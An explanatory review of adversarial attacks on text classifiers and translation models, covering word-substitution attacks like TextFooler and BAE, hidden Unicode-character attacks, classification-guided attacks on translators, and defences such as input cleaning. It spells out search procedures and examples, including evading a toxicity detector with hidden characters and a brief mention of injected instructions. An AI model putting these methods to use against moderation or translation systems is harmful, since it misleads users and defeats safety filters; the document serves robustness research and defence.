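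In Sun and Miceli-Barone's test, an example translation helped larger Llama 2 models resist injected instructions. The test did not involve typos, but ordinary typos do little harm to strong models' translations anyway.

Correcting spelling before translation can make a strong translation model's output worse. Cleaning is safer when it removes only what carries no meaning for a reader, such as invisible characters in most texts.

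### Does a defence survive a different attack?

Belinkov and Bisk's results show that practice with one kind of misspelling may not help with another. Stability training has a similar limit for changes to whole words. These are Chinese–English BLEU scores after five random changes to each sentence:

| Training | No changes | Neighbouring words swapped | Words replaced | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
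| Ordinary | 41.4 | 33.0 | 21.0 | 28.7 |
| Stability, word replacement | 43.6 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 31.8 |
| Stability, vector noise | 44.4 | 35.8 | 24.6 | 30.9 |

Stability training with replaced words raised BLEU by 9.4 on test sentences with replaced words, but by only about 3 on sentences with swapped or deleted words. The same model also gained 2.2 BLEU on unchanged sentences, so little of its robustness carried over to swaps and deletions.

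Random changes are also easier to withstand than a search for the most damaging ones. Doubly adversarial training uses gradients to find its training examples, but to test it, Cheng and colleagues replaced words at random with similar ones, made 100 versions of each sentence and kept the most fluent, rather than searching for the most damaging. An attacker with white-box access would compute new gradients on the defended model and look for remaining weaknesses. To measure protection against attackers, researchers would have to run this search on the defended model and check that the altered sentences keep their meaning.

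### Do large pretrained models still need these defences?

The results for stability training and doubly adversarial training come from models trained on at most 4.5 million sentence pairs, far less text than current language models learn from. Some results suggest that the benefit shrinks with more data. Xu and colleagues' defence replaces a tenth of the source words with made-up ones and trains an extra layer to restore the internal vectors of the clean sentence. It improved the translation of Chinese social media posts by 1.6 BLEU for a model trained on 1.25 million pairs, but by only 0.26 for a system trained on 25 million pairs and then on social media text. BPE-dropout remained more useful with more data, improving the translation of misspelt text by 1.7 BLEU with 16 million pairs.

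More recent work on tasks other than translation suggests that tokenization and training on noisy text still matter. Tao and colleagues tested 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When words were missing, the models' next-word predictions degraded at nearly the same rate, with a spread of 2.0% between models. The spread rose to 4.8% when characters were randomly replaced, which Tao and colleagues attribute largely to differences between tokenizers. A better tokenizer might therefore help with misspellings but is unlikely to help with missing words. Tao and colleagues also report that training on noisy text improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% while preserving performance on clean text. *TokSuite* (2025) compares tokenizers on typos and missing spaces, but it also measures accuracy rather than translation quality.

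Byte-level models may be most useful for languages with little training text. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul--English* (2026) describes ByT5 as particularly well suited to such languages, because subword tokenizers can split their words into too many pieces. Tangkhul, a language of northeast India, is absent from mT5's training data. Slower translation may be acceptable for a language like this, but it is hard to justify just to handle typos in English or German, since large subword models already handle most of them.

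## How are text classifiers attacked, and do the same inputs mislead translators?

Researchers developed many of the best-known text attacks to fool classifiers, where success is easy to measure. A classifier chooses among a few labels, so an attack succeeds if it changes the label, and checking this requires no reference translation. It is less clear whether the altered texts would also mislead a translation model, or even whether readers would agree that they mean the same as the originals.

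### The standard test sets

Most of these attacks use at least one of four English datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences and phrases from film reviews | Positive, negative | 67,349 labelled phrases |
| MR | Sentences from film reviews, about 20 words each | Positive, negative | About 9,000 for training, 1,000 for testing |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews | Positive, negative | 25,000 for training, 25,000 for testing |
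| AG's News | News items, about 43 words each | World, sports, business, science | 120,000 for training, 7,600 for testing |

SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and MR stands for Movie Reviews. Both take their text from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on the other. The SST-2 phrases come from only 11,855 sentences, so many of them are pieces of the same sentence.

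These datasets are popular largely because they are convenient. Attacking short texts takes few queries, and TextAttack, an open-source library of published attacks, includes classifiers already trained on several of the datasets. Researchers can therefore test a new attack and its predecessors on the same models. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, chose sentiment because anyone can judge it without special knowledge. Other researchers attack detectors of spam, fake news and abuse, which some people have a motive to evade.

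### How TextFooler and BAE choose their words

TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces a few words with near-synonyms. It needs only black-box access, provided that the classifier returns a probability for each label. For a text x with the correct label y, it works as follows:

1. It removes each word wᵢ in turn and measures the word's importance, which is how far the probability of the correct label falls: I(wᵢ) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without wᵢ).
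2. Starting with the most important word, it looks up words whose vectors point in a similar direction. It leaves function words such as "the" alone.
3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It also discards those that change the sentence too much according to a sentence encoder, a network that represents a whole sentence as one vector.
4. It submits the remaining versions to the classifier and keeps the most damaging one. If the label hasn't changed, it moves on to the next most important word.

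The attack stops when the label changes or there are no words left to try. Suppose a classifier gives "a powerful and dramatic film" a 90% probability of being positive. Removing "powerful" lowers this to 62%, removing "dramatic" to 81%, and removing "film" to 89%, so the attack starts with "powerful". Replacing it with "strong" gives 85% and with "emphatic" 55%, so the attack keeps "emphatic". Replacing "dramatic" with "theatrical" then lowers the probability to 46%, which changes the label to negative. This takes seven queries: one for the original, three for removals and three for replacements. Jin and colleagues point out that computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

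BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), hides a word in the input and uses BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words, to predict replacements. It then filters the predictions and tries them on the classifier. BAE can also insert new words, although the version in TextAttack only replaces existing ones.

BERT's suggestions fit the context, so they usually read more naturally than synonyms chosen without it. But a word can fit the context and still change the meaning. Both "wonderful" and "dreadful" fit into "the film was ___", and the part-of-speech filter allows the swap because both are adjectives. Only the sentence encoder is left to reject "dreadful", and it may rate the two sentences as similar because all their other words are the same.

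### Success rates in two recent studies

In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) compared BAE with two other attacks. A2T uses gradients to rank the words and then replaces them with near-synonyms. GAversary, their own method, is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate sets of replacements, combines the more successful sets and adds new replacements at random positions. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent. WordCNN is a small convolutional network and WordLSTM is a recurrent one.

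| Dataset and classifier | No attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, WordCNN | 76.8 | 27.6 | 44.3 | 5.8 |
| MR, WordLSTM | 77.9 | 25.0 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| MR, BERT | 84.2 | 36.5 | 59.8 | 19.5 |
| AG's News, WordCNN | 91.6 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 56.9 |
| AG's News, WordLSTM | 91.6 | 73.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| AG's News, BERT | 95.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 73.2 |

The attack success rate is the lost accuracy divided by the original accuracy. Against BERT, BAE succeeded on 57% of correctly labelled film reviews but only 14% of correctly labelled news items. One reason may be that the sentiment of a short review can depend on a single adjective, whereas nearly every noun in a sports report points to sport, and near-synonyms of those nouns usually do too. GAversary reduced accuracy more than BAE on both datasets, but it changed 21% of the words in the reviews, compared with 14% for BAE, and needed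 about twice as many queries.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports a 93.75% success rate for TextFooler against BERT on SST-2. BERT labelled 48 of the 100 inputs correctly. TextFooler skipped the other 52 and changed the label of 45 of the 48 by replacing about a fifth of the words. Random guessing between two labels would also be right about half the time, so this copy of BERT had apparently not learned the task, and the output of a model that is guessing is easy to change.

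Their results for more robust models are just as uncertain. BERTAttack, a method similar to BAE, had a 0% success rate against RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, but on only seven inputs. An attack that works a third of the time would fail on all seven in about 6% of such experiments.

The classifiers in both studies are much older than the studies. The most recent is Flan-T5, from 2022, which Gidatkar and colleagues used. These success rates are therefore weak evidence about the language models that people now use to classify text.

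### Do the altered texts keep their original label?

When an attack changes a classifier's prediction, the classifier is wrong only if the original label is still correct for the edited text. In one review from Singh and colleagues' experiments, the BAE attack changed "tears cascade over the screen" to "greed cascade over the pages", "sorrow" to "humor" and "melodrama" to "shame". The correct label for the edited review is unclear.

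In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms and found that 38% of the perturbations introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the requirements for similarity and grammar, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Much of the attacks' success therefore depended on loose filters, although some of the lost successes may have been valid, because a stricter filter also rejects some acceptable substitutes.

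Dyrmishi and colleagues carried out a much larger test with 378 adults, of whom they recruited 200 through a paid survey platform. They ran nine word-replacement attacks, including TextFooler and BAE, on classifiers of film and service reviews. Participants labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They later compared altered texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). These are some of the results:

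| Texts | Given the original label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

TextFooler's texts looked more suspicious than BAE's, but readers gave them the original label nearly as often as they did for unaltered texts. Readers' labels for BAE's more natural texts matched the original barely more often than chance, as one would expect from an attack that chooses words because they fit the context.

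The labels allow a rough estimate of how many BAE texts had changed sentiment. Suppose that BAE reversed the sentiment of a share s of the texts, left the rest alone, and readers judged both groups as reliably as they judged the originals. Then

0.888 × (1 − s) + 0.112 × s = 0.554

and s is about 43%. If those texts were instead so confusing that readers had to guess, the share would be about 86%. BAE's 57% success rate against BERT on MR would shrink to about 32% if 43% of its successes were reversals. That is only an illustration, since the two studies used different classifiers and mixtures of reviews.

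The survey probably overstates how suspicious readers would be in ordinary life. It began by telling participants that a program had altered some of the texts, and half of the texts in the first part were altered. It also showed roughly equal numbers of lightly and heavily edited texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, and readers found the heavily edited ones more suspicious. This objection applies less to the labels, because the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers chose the original label.

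### Why the same edit may not mislead a translator

A valid attack has to meet different requirements in translation than in classification. An edit to a classifier's input may change the facts as long as the correct label stays the same. A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item about a law on space tourism, and Singh and colleagues found that the attacks often replaced names, such as "Melbourne" with another Australian city. None of these edits changes the topic, so a wrong topic label would be the classifier's mistake. But a translator given "Thursday" should write the word for Thursday, so the correct translation changes with the edit.

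Even a fair synonym can affect the two kinds of model differently. A2T also replaced "powerful" with "emphatic" in a positive review. A sentiment classifier has to decide whether "emphatic" is praise, and it may have seen few reviews that use the word. A translator only needs an equivalent word in the other language, and the reader can judge whether it is praise. Other edits affect the translator more. When Wallace and colleagues changed "100°F" to "102°F", Google's translation turned a dangerous temperature into mild weather, but the same edit would probably not change the topic or sentiment label of the English text.

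In *Lost in Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) found that most of the attacks on classifiers they tested stopped working after the altered text went through round-trip translation. A likely reason is that an attack such as TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so the altered text is often only narrowly misclassified. Suppose an altered positive review has a logit of 1.1 for "negative" and 1.0 for "positive". Any rewording that shifts the difference by more than 0.1 toward "positive" restores the correct label, and round-trip translation rewords much of a sentence.

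The rewording may also undo the attack's edit. Translation models tend to produce common expressions, so an unusual word such as "emphatic" can come back as "strong" or "powerful". The attack used that word because one particular classifier handled it badly, so replacing it may remove the effect.

A restored label doesn't show that the translation was good, however, because a translator could get the names, numbers and half the plot wrong and still produce a recognisably positive text. The label also doesn't show that translators resist attacks in general, since these attacks were designed to mislead a classifier. An attacker who expected the text to be translated could include the translator in the search, and researchers have adapted TextFooler and BAE to attack translation models directly.

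### Changes that readers can't see

Word replacements are hard to evaluate because they change what the reader sees. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, avoid this problem by changing only how the computer stores the text. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, assigns a number to each of more than 140,000 characters. Some of them look identical, some have no visible form, and some rearrange or delete their neighbours on the screen. This allows four kinds of attack:

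| Kind of change | Example | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | A zero-width space in the middle of "father" | "fat" and "her" with an extra character between them |
| Look-alikes (homoglyphs) | A Cyrillic "а" instead of a Latin "a" in "paypal" | A word in two alphabets |
| Reorderings | "4321" with a control character that displays it as "1234" | "4321" |
| Deletions | An extra letter followed by a backspace | The extra letter and the backspace |

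In 2021, Google Translate correctly translated "paypal" into Russian as "PayPal", but when one letter of the input was Cyrillic, it returned "папа" (father). In an example of a reordering attack, the English text on the screen was "Send money to account 1234", but the French translation gave the account number as 4321.

A reader sees the same sentence before and after the edit, so no similarity score or survey is needed to show that the meaning is preserved. In the account example, the model correctly translated the digits it received, and the mistake was to pass it the stored text without first working out what the reader would see. Where the mistake occurred doesn't matter to someone who sends money to the wrong account, so it makes sense to attribute the error to the whole translation system and not just the neural network.

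### Searching for the best hidden changes

Boucher and colleagues use differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. Each candidate is a list of numbers that determines where the changes go and which characters to use. The search starts with 32 random candidates and tries to improve each one. It picks three others at random, a, b and c, and calculates

new value = a + F × (b − c)

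for each number in the list, where F sets the size of the step. If the numbers stand for positions 4, 18 and 10 in the sentence, and F is 0.5, the new position is 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. The new candidate takes some of its numbers from this formula and the rest from the old candidate, and replaces the old one if it does at least as well. The search runs for at most 10 rounds.

An untargeted attack on a translator searches for the input that changes the translation most. Levenshtein distance measures this change as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one translation into the other. A targeted attack searches for an input that brings the output closer to a chosen text. Attacks can also search for inputs that take the model as long as possible to process.

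Finding an adversarial example took an average of 432 seconds for translation, 51 for inference and 18 for detecting toxic comments. An attacker may not need to search, however. Boucher (2024) writes in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* that when he made examples by hand, the first or second random change usually worked, particularly against classifiers.

### The effect on translation

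The main translation experiment used 500 English sentences and a Transformer from Facebook that translates English into French. Each attack could make up to five changes, where a change was an invisible character, a look-alike character, a swap of neighbouring characters, or an extra letter followed by a backspace. All four kinds lowered BLEU, and more changes generally lowered it further.

Boucher and colleagues show how the damage grows for the sentence "And I think about my father." Every version looks identical on the screen:

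| Invisible characters added | BLEU | The French output, in English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | And I think it's the end of the road for my father. |
| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that worry about my body fat worries her. |
| 3 | 1.9 | A statement that one person's soul must not be confused with another's |
| 5 | 0.9 | "And" repeated dozens of times |

Invisible characters cause the first two errors by splitting words. One splits "about" into "a" and "bout", and "bout", which is also French for "end", appears in the translation. Another splits "father" into "fat" and "her". These errors are more dangerous than the repeated "and" because a French reader has no reason to suspect that a fluent sentence about a father's last days is a mistranslation.

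The same changes can slow a translator down. On text chosen for this purpose, the model took at least twice as long per sentence, and reorderings caused the longest delays. Sending many such texts at once could overload a translation service.

Boucher and colleagues also attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translation service. Both services charge for use, so the researchers tried only 20 sentences on each and shortened the search to three rounds. Translation quality fell on both services, and sentences altered to mislead one also worked against the other. The experiment shows that both services were vulnerable in 2021, but 20 sentences give only a rough estimate of how vulnerable.

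*Fall of Giants* (2021) describes an attack on commercial text services that uses 24 different invisible characters. According to *Invisible Threats* (2023), the attack made Google Translate give wrong results.

### The effect on classifiers

Boucher and colleagues also ran the four kinds of attack on several classification tasks. In the targeted attacks, they took each possible label in turn and searched for an input that would produce it.

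| Task | Attacked model | Inputs | Result with up to five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's Toxic Content Classifier | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Google's Perspective service | 50 | Fewer toxic comments detected |
| Inference, untargeted | RoBERTa | 500 | Large drop after a single change |
| Inference, targeted | RoBERTa | 100 | Up to 80.0% success |
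| Finding names, targeted | BERT | 500 | Up to 90.2% success |
| Recognising emotions, targeted | DistilBERT | 500 | Up to 79.2% success |

In one example, adding letters and backspaces to "You are a coward and a fool" cut the estimated probability that it is toxic from 96.8% to 8.2%. In the targeted inference test, hiding the probabilities from the attacker hardly helped, as the attack still succeeded 79.6% of the time when the model returned only a label. TextFooler could not rank words by importance from labels alone.

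Some of the targeted success rates look inflated. The inference test has three labels, one of which is already correct, so about 33% of the attacks "succeed" with no change to the text. The emotion test has six labels, so the baseline would be about 17% for an accurate classifier. The attack on name finding counts as successful if the model gives the chosen label to any token in the sentence. This criterion is easy to meet because the hidden characters also break words into more tokens.

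Boucher and colleagues used TextAttack and the inference model to compare their attacks, which make hidden changes, with five that make visible ones. With 10 hidden changes, the success rates were similar. But an attacker can add more hidden changes without making the text look any stranger.

Boucher and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence on whether the same inputs mislead classifiers and translators. Look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions worked against both. Invisible characters damaged translation and inference but had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, the name finder or the emotion classifier. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenizers discard invisible characters, or that the training data included them. If the tokenizers are the reason, a model's vulnerability to this attack depends more on how its software preprocesses text than on its task.

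However, the experiments ran a separate search for each model, so they show that the same kinds of change work on different tasks, not that one altered sentence would mislead both a translator and a classifier. Boucher and colleagues describe a situation where misleading both would matter. Moderators who don't speak a country's language may rely on machine translation and toxicity detection, and a government that wanted to incite violence could use hidden characters to disrupt both.

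### Cleaning the input

The model does not need retraining if the system can recover the text that a reader would see. The most general method is to display the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR). When Boucher and colleagues did this with the sentences they had altered to mislead the translation model, it stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used look-alike characters. It also lowered the BLEU score on ordinary sentences by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread them.

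Cheaper methods deal with one kind of change at a time:

- A program can remove invisible characters, although some languages need them. Persian, for example, uses the zero-width non-joiner in normal spelling.
- It can replace look-alikes with the usual characters, but a Cyrillic "а" is correct in a Russian word, so the program has to consider the surrounding letters. Unicode is also so large that a complete list of replacements is hard to compile.
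- It can put reordered characters into the order in which they appear on the screen, using the same published rules that browsers follow.
- It can carry out the deletions, or warn the user about them, since ordinary text has little use for a stored backspace.

OCR software can itself introduce hidden characters. *Invisible Threats* investigates a tampered OCR program that adds invisible characters when it reads an image containing a secret pattern. Any system using the output would then receive altered text that looks normal to anyone who checks it. Removing invisible characters after OCR as well is therefore safer.

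The four kinds of change also differ in how easily they reach a victim. Most programs don't copy deleted characters to the clipboard, so an attacker who uses deletions generally has to send the text straight to the model. Invisible characters and look-alikes are easier to spread. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that both survive delivery by SMS and its successor RCS, and that the messages look the same on Android phones and iPhones. Someone who pasted such a message into a translator would probably unknowingly pass on the hidden changes.

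### Hidden characters and large language models

Later work has extended these tests to language models, but not to translation. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applies the same four kinds of change to program code and tests how well GPT models understand it. Boucher's thesis covers Bing's GPT-4 chat and Google's Bard as part of a study of search engines.

Some of these attacks may do less harm to a translator built on a current language model. Older models replaced any character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, and a few of these could ruin the output. Many newer tokenizers can represent any character, if necessary as several bytes, so the model receives a different input for each one. An invisible character in the middle of "father" can still split the word, but language models often recognise words that are split in unusual ways, so it would probably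 do little damage.

The account number is a harder case. A language model can infer from the rest of the sentence that a strangely split word is "father", but nothing in the sentence indicates whether the account is 1234 or 4321. To output the number shown on the screen, the model would have to detect the control character and apply its effect correctly. A cleaning program can do this reliably with a fixed rule, so cleaning the input is worthwhile even if the translator is otherwise very robust.

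Anyone with access to a translation model can now test it with TextAttack, which includes the four attacks from *Bad Characters* and can search for the changes that lower BLEU most. For texts with account numbers or doses, it would be more useful to check whether the numbers in the translation match those shown on screen in the source text.

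## Does a changed sentiment or topic label show that a translation has gone wrong?

If a review praises a film but its French translation condemns the film, the translation is probably wrong, and a sentiment classifier can find such cases without a reference translation. Researchers can therefore test a translation model by perturbing the source text, translating it, and classifying the translation. The attack succeeds if the label changes. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2024) call their version of this attack ACT in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*. They argue that it does more harm than an attack that only lowers BLEU, because the label reflects the overall meaning of the translation.

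Checking sentiment is sensible because overlap scores barely change when a single word turns praise into criticism. Saadany (2021), in *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems*, found that adding a measure of sentiment can significantly improve how well some standard metrics agree with human judgement. But a positive or negative label leaves out nearly everything else in the text, and the classifier can assign the wrong label.

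### How ACT searches for a changed label

ACT modifies TextFooler and BAE, two word-replacement attacks on classifiers. It sends each altered sentence to the translation model, then labels the translation with a classifier the attacker supplies. It needs only black-box access to the translation model.

TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes. ACT continues until the new translation meets two conditions:

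BLEU(M(x), M(x′)) < 0.4

max over i ≠ c of wᵢ − w_c > 2

Here M is the translation model, c is the original label, and wᵢ is the classifier's logit for label i on the new translation. The BLEU condition requires the new translation to differ substantially from the original one, and the logit condition requires the classifier to change its label with confidence. With two labels, a logit lead of 2 gives the new label a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 88%.

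ACT also changes the order in which the search tries words. A word's score is its effect on the classifier's output plus α times its effect on the translation, with α set to 3. Suppose "dull" has an effect of 1.5 on the classifier and 0.2 on the translation, while "plot" has effects of 0.6 and 0.7. Then "dull" scores 1.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.1 and "plot" scores 0.6 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.7, so ACT tries "plot" first, even though "dull" has a larger effect on the classifier.

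The search could still succeed by exploiting a quirk of its classifier. To guard against this, Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on translations of each dataset's training texts. The search uses one based on GPT-2, and the success rate counts label changes according to another based on BERT. On ordinary French translations of SST-2, the two were right 88.9% and 90.9% of the time. These are the success rates against Marian from English into French:

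| Attack | SST-2 (sentiment) | MR (sentiment) | AG's News (topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 8.95% | 8.78% | 2.02% |
| Seq2Sick, adapted | 2.14% | 3.80% | – |
| TransFool | 10.21% | 10.56% | 3.30% |
| ACT, based on BAE | 38.08% | 31.64% | 7.58% |
| ACT, based on TextFooler | 40.23% | 36.37% | 22.84% |

The TextFooler version changed the label about four times as often as TransFool on SST-2 and seven times as often on AG's News. It did about as well against mBART50, with 39.35% on SST-2 and 27.85% on AG's News.

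These comparisons mainly show that a search finds more label changes when it is designed to find them. TransFool aims to lower BLEU and doesn't use a classifier. Still, the TextFooler version also produced translations that were less like the originals, with an average BLEU of 29.7 on SST-2 compared with 44.9 for TransFool. The BAE version averaged 45.7, which is above its limit of 40, so the search and the evaluation may have computed BLEU differently.

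To support the claim about overall meaning, Sadrizadeh and colleagues looked at the older attacks on mBART50. Translations of SST-2 after TransFool's attack had an average BLEU of 43.7 against the original translations, and 37.2 when the label had changed. For the nearest-neighbour attack on MR, the figures were 45.7 and 32.1. Label changes thus tended to accompany larger changes in the translation. But a more drastic edit to the source text would also cause both, even if the model translated the edited text perfectly.

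### Attacking the translator, the classifier or both

An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to measure their contribution, shows what the stopping conditions do. These results are for the TextFooler version against Marian on SST-2:

| Stopping condition | Success rate | BLEU between translations | Similarity of source texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of label | 28.12% | 58.2 | 0.89 |
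| Lead of 2 in the logits | 37.70% | 52.2 | 0.87 |
| BLEU below 0.4 | 36.19% | 31.9 | 0.85 |
| Both | 40.23% | 29.7 | 0.84 |

Harder conditions probably raise the success rate because a search that stops at the first change of label often only just fools its own classifier, and the separate classifier still assigns the original label. Continuing the search produces translations that both classifiers give a new label. However, it also moves the source texts further from the originals, so some of the extra damage may come from changes in their meaning.

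In a variant of ACT, the attacker tries to mislead the whole pipeline of translator and classifier. Such pipelines are useful for classifying texts in a language that has no good classifier. This variant succeeds much more often, and the translations stay closer to the originals, with a BLEU of 59. A wrong label harms the pipeline's owner whether the translator or the classifier caused it, for instance when an attacker gets a threat past a moderation system.

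Another variant is designed to fool only the classifier. It requires the new translation to have a BLEU of at least 0.8 against the original, and sets α to −7 so that the search avoids words that affect the translation. In the earlier example, "dull" now scores 0.1 and "plot" scores −4.3, so the search starts with "dull". The resulting translations had an average BLEU of 72. Sadrizadeh and colleagues doubt that this variant is useful in practice, but it shows that a label can change while the translation hardly does.

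### Real errors and false alarms

A change of label and a wrong translation can each occur without the other:

| | Translation wrong | Translation right |
|---|---|---|
| **Label changed** | Real error: an "unfunny" comedy becomes a fun one | False alarm: the classifier misreads a good translation, or the edit changed the tone of the source text |
| **Label unchanged** | Missed error: the review praises the wrong actor | Correct pass: the translation keeps both the facts and the tone |

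ACT's success rate counts everything in the top row. Some of the published examples are clearly translation errors. In a review that called a film a "startlingly unfunny comedy", the attack changed "the funniest thing in the world" to "the funniest one in the world". An English reader would hardly notice the change, but mBART50's French translation then called the film a "surprisingly fun comedy". In another review, Marian translated "distasteful" into German as "geschmackvollsten" (most tasteful).

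Other examples are harder to judge. The attack changed "a solidly entertaining little film" to "a solidly goofy little film". A goofy film may be good or bad, so even a faithful translation of the edited review might receive a negative label. Marian also mistranslated the review, describing the film as "complètement dégueulasse" (completely disgusting). The changed label alone doesn't show how much of the change came from the edit and how much from the mistranslation.

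Sadrizadeh and colleagues estimated how often the source text's sentiment had changed by running an English classifier on the altered reviews. It gave 72% of them the same label as the originals. When they required the search to keep the English label, its success rate fell from 40.23% to 33.92%. Most successes therefore don't depend on reversing the English sentiment, as measured by that classifier. But the English classifier can also be fooled, and an edit can change much of a review's meaning without changing its label.

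Sadrizadeh and colleagues did not have people check the sentiment of the English text that ACT altered. They relied on earlier human evaluations of TextFooler and BAE, which is risky because ACT uses different stopping conditions. Readers surveyed by Dyrmishi and colleagues also often disagreed with the original labels of BAE's texts.

SST-2 reviews altered to mislead Marian's English–French model also changed the label when other models translated them. This happened for 25% to 32% of reviews when mBART50 translated them into French or another Marian model translated them into German. As with TransFool, some of this transfer may come from changes in the English rather than from weaknesses the models share.

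A translation can also be wrong before the attack begins. In one review, the actor Robin Williams "absolutely nails" a character's strangeness. Marian translated "nails" as "clous", which means metal nails, and the classifier still labelled the result positive. When the attack replaced "absolutely" with "too", the translation became "trop clous" and the label became negative. The worst mistake, "clous", was in both translations, and the change of label mostly reflects the edit to the review.

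The classifiers' training may explain why they accept such mistakes. *Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020), a paper on translating Arabic reviews, notes that sentiment classifiers can learn from mistranslated text, especially when the errors are consistent. ACT's classifiers learned from the attacked model's translations. If Marian regularly writes "clous" where English reviewers praise an actor, the classifier can learn to treat the word as praise, even though it would confuse a French reader.

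Labels also shift without an attack. Salameh, Mohammad and Kiritchenko (2015), in *Sentiment after Translation*, translated Arabic social media posts into English and found that both human and machine translation preserved sentiment to varying degrees. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, report that both people and machines tend towards the amount of sentiment usual in the target language. A small change in sentiment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a translation is bad.

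Classifier errors can be large compared with these shifts. In *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023), the median accuracy of sentiment labels on tweets was 65% in the original languages and 70% after Google Translate translated the tweets into English. The English classifier was probably better, so some labels changed because the original ones were wrong. *Machine Translation for Machines* (2019) trains a translation model to make a sentiment classifier's task easier. This improved classification, but translations that are easier to classify are not necessarily better for readers.

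### Making news sound more positive or negative

In *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Raina and Gales (2023) develop a similar attack but describe its goal as changing how a reader perceives the translation. For example, a seller might want reviews to sound more positive in translation, or "I won the competition" might become "I hardly won the competition". Asking readers about every attempt would be too expensive, so they use a sentiment classifier instead.

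They attacked the models that Facebook submitted to the 2019 WMT news task, translating between English and German and between English and Russian, with 2,000 test examples. Let φ be the sentiment score and x₋ₜ the source text without word t. The attack ranks words by

S(xₜ) = |φ(M(x₋ₜ)) − φ(M(x))|

and replaces the highest-ranked words with synonyms. If a translation has a positive score of 0.40, and removing one source word raises it to 0.65, that word's rank score is 0.25. The attack also limits the share of words it replaces, keeps the source text's sentiment label, and rejects sentences that a language model finds much less probable than usual.

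Attacks on German source texts raised the share of English translations labelled with the sentiment the attacker wanted, positive or negative, by more than 30%, presumably meaning percentage points. Attacks on Russian source texts raised it by less than 20%. Raina and Gales also applied the same kind of synonym replacement directly to the English translations. This worked better than attacking the Russian texts, but worse than attacking the German ones unless more than 40% of the words were replaced. Their explanation is that direct replacement allows only synonyms, while the translation model can introduce words with a much stronger sentiment.

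The examples they print are less alarming. In a German football report, the attack raised the positive score from 8% to 61%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Own goal | The defender "unluckily booked an own goal" | The defender "netted an own goal" |
| Late goal | Özil "secured the win" | Özil "made sure" |

The new translation loses "unluckily", but "netted" is better English than "booked", and few readers would find the report much more cheerful. In a Russian example, the attack inserted words meaning "for the benefit of" before "NATO". In the resulting translation, a deal would let Skopje "benefit NATO and the EU", and the translation's positive score rose from 21% to 48%. The model had largely translated the altered sentence correctly.

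The substituted words may also not be true synonyms. The German attack replaced "Schluss" (the end of the match) with "Ausgang" (an exit or outcome) and "Entscheidung" (here, the deciding goal) with "Beschluss" (a formal resolution). *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found this problem in PWWS, the attack whose word ranking Raina and Gales adapted. On AG's News, 75.4% of PWWS's replacements were synonyms of a different sense of the original word.

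Raina and Gales asked people to check several parts of the experiment. Three volunteers tried to tell altered source texts from authentic ones and were right 49% to 54% of the time, about the same as guessing. For German and Russian, however, they also saw Google's English translations of the sentences, which can hide clumsy grammar. A careful German reader would notice the wrong article in "für die Beschluss", which appears in the altered German.

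The volunteers also compared the sentiment of 50 pairs of original and altered source texts in each direction. They found it unchanged in all of the English pairs, 98% of the Russian pairs and 96% of the German pairs. This is direct evidence, missing from ACT's evaluation, that the attack usually preserved the sentiment of the source text.

Finally, the volunteers labelled English translations as positive or negative, and Raina and Gales compared their answers with the classifier's:

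| Direction | Without an attack | With an attack |
|---|---|---|
| German–English | 93% | 89% |
| Russian–English | 92% | 87% |

They conclude that the attack mainly misleads the translation model and not the classifier. But they sampled 50 translations with each label, whether or not the attack had changed the label, so the sample may include many that the attack barely affected. Suppose only a quarter of the German–English sample had changed label, and the volunteers agreed with the classifier on 93% of the rest. An overall agreement of 89% would then mean an agreement of (0.89 − 0.75 × 0.93) / 0.25, or 77%, on the translations whose label had changed.

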